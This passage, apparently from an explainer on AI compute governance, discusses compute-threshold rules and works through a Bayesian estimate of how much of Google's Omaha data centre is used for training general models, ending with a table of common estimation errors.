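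Critics also object that computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, so a threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, the better model. Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter, and that developers can estimate how much computation they will use before they start training. The EU's law presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies but has little to do with a model's abilities.

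*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful, which would be a problem for both kinds of rule. A training total leaves out any extra computation that a finished model uses to improve its answers. A cluster rule would at least show where a company could do that extra computation on a large scale.

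## A worked judgement on a site whose use is undisclosed

Google has not said how it uses its data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but rates this "speculative", the lowest of the three confidence levels in its database. The site is a useful example because outsiders have fairly good evidence about its size but very little about its use.

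### The size of the site

Epoch AI last updated its Omaha figures on 3 September 2026. *AI data centers updates*, its log of changes to the database, lists none for Omaha between 5 November and 5 December, so these are still the newest figures. But the latest satellite image behind them dates from mid-May, when two buildings were running, with 158 megawatts and 88,000 H100e between them. The third building, which accounts for the other 111,000 of the site's 199,000 H100e, looked almost finished, and Epoch AI assumed that it would open on 30 June. It is very probably running by now, but no public evidence confirms it.

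The chips are a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha has four types of TPU (v5e, v5p, v6e and v7), based on the chips Google owned when each building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln* give estimates for three other Google sites in the area.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | User listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
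| Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | DeepMind (speculative) |
| Council Bluffs (East) | 237 MW | 339,000 | 1,430 | DeepMind (speculative) |
| Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 | 430 | DeepMind (speculative) |
| Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 | 1,400 | None |

Three of the sites have the same estimated power, but their estimated computing capacity differs by a factor of up to 3.4 because Epoch AI assumes they use different chips. Such assumptions can change suddenly. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

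Epoch AI's usual error factor of 1.4 gives Omaha a range of about 170 to 330 megawatts. For computing capacity, a further factor of 1.5 for the choice of chips seems reasonable. If the two errors are independent, they combine to:

e^√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.7

The range is then about 120,000 to 340,000 H100e, if the third building is running.

### A question that records could settle

"Does DeepMind use Omaha?" is a poor question, because the answer would be yes even if DeepMind ran only one small experiment there or used the site mainly to serve its Gemini models to customers.

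"Does Google train Gemini there?" is not much better. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google trained that family of models on several "pods" of 8,960 v5p chips. At 16-bit precision, a pod is about as fast as 4,150 H100s. Even if ten pods at Omaha had worked on Gemini for three months, they would have used only about 5% of what the site can do in a year:

10 × 4,150 × (3 ÷ 12) ÷ 199,000 ≈ 5%

A better question is whether training Google's general models will take more than half of Omaha's chip-hours from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. "Training" here includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments that prepare for them. It excludes recommender systems, serving customers and anything a tenant such as Anthropic trains. Each chip-hour should count in proportion to the chip's speed, since the newest TPUs at the site are many times faster than the oldest. Someone with Google's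 job records could then answer the question. Epoch AI doesn't expect a fourth building until January 2028, so the site should stay the same size throughout the period.

### The starting probability

Before looking at Omaha itself, an analyst can ask how much of Google's computing goes to training general models. DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute is about 46%. If DeepMind uses about half of that for research and development, as OpenAI did in 2025, the result is:

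46% × 50% = 23%

SemiAnalysis's estimate, about 40%, is higher.

To turn a share of Google's computing into a probability for one site, the analyst has to assume how Google divides its work among sites. If a quarter of the capacity were for training general models and each site did only one kind of work, a typical site would have a 25% chance of being a training site. If every site instead had the same mix of work, training would take a quarter of the chip-hours at Omaha, so the chance that it took more than half there would be zero.

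Google mixes its work to some extent. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TPU fleet for Google's internal work that handles training, live services and bulk inference, meaning large batches of requests that nobody is waiting for. The mix of job sizes changed greatly within a year, as the jobs that needed the most chips took a growing share. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers, the type of neural network behind Gemini, make up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs, so about a quarter is something else.

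On the other hand, a very large run needs thousands of connected chips at once, which is a reason to keep some sites mostly for training. A starting probability of 25% is a compromise between full specialisation, which would imply 23% to 40%, and heavy mixing, which would imply much less.

### What the evidence about Omaha is worth

The likelihood ratios below, for training taking more than half of Omaha's chip-hours, are judgements, not measurements.

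The TPU types get a ratio of 1 because the list of chips contains almost no information about Omaha's use. Epoch AI would have inferred much the same chips for any Google site that opened on the same dates. The list looks like a mixture of training and inference chips, since Jouppi and colleagues class the v5p and the v7 (Ironwood) as training chips and describe the v6 generation as focused on inference.

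Even a confirmed list would not help much. Google trained some of the first Gemini models on the v5e, according to *Gemini* (2023), although Jouppi and colleagues don't include that chip among their training TPUs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes experiments that used v5p and v6e chips in the same training run.

The links to nearby sites are the best evidence for training, and a ratio of 3 seems fair. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), a SemiAnalysis analysis, put Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs about 15 miles apart and Lincoln about 50 miles away. It reported that Google was upgrading the sites with high-bandwidth fibre, and forecast that the four would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

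The forecast was about right on capacity. The four sites in the table have 852 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,020 megawatts with cooling at a peak PUE of 1.2. But public information doesn't show whether Google uses them together for training.

Google would almost certainly want fast links to a site it meant for training Gemini, say nine times in ten. It might also build them to three in ten of its other large sites, because search and cloud storage move a lot of data too. On these estimates, fast links are three times as likely at a Gemini training site as at another large Google site (90 ÷ 30 = 3).

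Fibre may become a weaker sign of a site's use. The method Douillard describes is a version of DiLoCo in which no group of chips has to wait for the others. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If Google trained its largest models this way, it could use sites with fairly ordinary connections. The evidence so far comes from much smaller runs. The experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) used thousands of real chips, and only the simulations involved millions.

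Google's statements about Gemini are harder to assess. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told DCD that the company doesn't disclose how many locations it used to train Gemini Ultra, its largest first-generation model. Omaha was not one of them, because its first building opened about four months after Google announced the model. Omaha is more likely to have been used for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained in several unnamed data centres. Jouppi and colleagues report that the training system made useful progress 93% of the time.

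These statements overlap heavily with the evidence about fibre, so a ratio of 1.5 for Omaha is enough. They are relevant to Omaha mainly because it has fast links to its neighbours, and Patel and colleagues had already used Gemini Ultra to support their argument. Once the analyst has counted the links, the statements add only some confidence that Google uses such links for training and that this works well. An analyst who saw only the statements might conclude that Google needs many connected sites for training and give Omaha a ratio of 3.

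The electricity grid also provides some evidence. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* describes how the company reduced the power used for machine learning during three grid events in the Omaha Public Power District's area, which Latitude Media dates to 2024. Some of the work could evidently be delayed, which is possible for training but usually not for live services.

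That is too general to be strong evidence. Google's *Our work to build a more sustainable future in Nebraska* describes work with the same utility for both its Papillion campus and the Omaha site, so the reductions may have happened at Papillion. Operators can also delay bulk inference, as they can training. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, writes that Google can limit or shift only "a portion" of its machine-learning work, and Wittenberg (2026), in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*, reports that Google can move tasks between data centres. The grid events therefore get a ratio of 1.

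Epoch AI's label also gets a ratio of 1, because it is a guess about the user and is probably based on public information the analyst has already considered.

### Combining the evidence

A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by the ratio for the links gives:

(1 ÷ 3) × 3 = 1, or 50%

If Google's statements were independent evidence with a ratio of 3, the result would be:

(1 ÷ 3) × 3 × 3 = 3, or 75%

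Because they largely repeat the first item, they add only a factor of 1.5:

(1 ÷ 3) × 3 × 1.5 = 1.5, or 60%

Counting the overlapping evidence at full strength would have added 15 percentage points. The analyst can avoid this by asking how likely the second piece of evidence is given the first. Suppose that, among sites with good fibre, Google would have made such statements about 90% of those used mostly for training and 60% of the others. The ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, even if the statements would have had a ratio of 3 on their own.

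The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% to 40% | 33% to 75% |
| Ratio for the links | 1.5 to 4 | 43% to 67% |
| Ratio for Google's statements, once the links are known | 1 to 3 | 50% to 75% |

The starting probability matters most, and it depends mainly on how far Google's sites specialise. If Google mixes different kinds of work heavily at each site, 10% is a better starting point, and training probably takes less than half of Omaha's chip-hours. A statement from Google about how it assigns work to its sites could help a great deal in settling this, but another satellite image would not.

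The result should also make sense for Google as a whole. Similar reasoning would give the three neighbouring sites about 60% each. If every site that passed the 50% mark did nothing but train general models, the four would provide about 500,000 H100e for training on average (60% of 837,000). That is possible, because DeepMind used about 790,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025, on the same assumption of one half, and has probably used more since. But 60% for every Google site would be too high, because it would imply that training took more of Google's computing than even SemiAnalysis estimates.

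### Reporting the result

The capacity and the use need separate numbers, because the evidence for the first is much better. A short report on Omaha could read:

As of 5 December 2026, Google's Omaha site probably has 170 to 330 megawatts of IT power and 120,000 to 340,000 H100 equivalents. This assumes that the third building, which looked almost finished in May, is now running. There is about a 60% chance that training Google's general models will take more than half of the site's chip-hours in the year to June 2027. With other reasonable starting assumptions, the chance is between 33% and 75%. If power readings showed that electricity use at Omaha and Papillion rose and fell together every few seconds, the chance would be over 90%.

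The last sentence assumes that such readings would be ten times as likely if Omaha were mostly for training, which would raise the odds from 1.5 to 15, or the probability from 60% to 94%. The utility could make the comparison if it meters both sites. Evidence against training could be just as strong. A credible report that Google had rented most of Omaha to outside customers might be a tenth as likely if the site were mostly for training as if it were not, which would lower the probability from 60% to 13%.

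The 60% is the probability that training takes more than half of the chip-hours, not the share of chip-hours it takes, so multiplying it by 199,000 H100e would not give the site's training capacity.

The judgement will need revising when the fourth building opens, since Google may fill it with its newest TPUs, the 8t for training or the 8i for inference. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google can now connect more than a million 8ts across several data centres as one training cluster. A purchase record showing mostly 8ts at Omaha would be much better evidence of the site's use than the current list of chips, which is inferred.

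Most mistakes in judgements like this one leave a visible symptom.

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Treating a guess as a fact | "Speculative" or "estimate" disappears when someone repeats the claim |
| Confusing the user with the use | "DeepMind uses the site" becomes "Google trains Gemini there" |
| Asking a question that nobody could settle | The claim says "mainly for training" but gives no share or period |
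| Leaving out the starting probability | The same argument would make every large Google site a training site |
| Counting evidence twice | Several clues come from one article, or matter only if another clue is true |
| Drawing conclusions from inferred chips | The chip list would be the same for any site of that age and owner |
| Using old images for a current figure | The estimate has a recent date, but the latest photograph is months older |
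| Looking only for support | Every likelihood ratio is above 1 |
| Being too precise | The probability is 63%, but a small change in one guess moves it by ten points |
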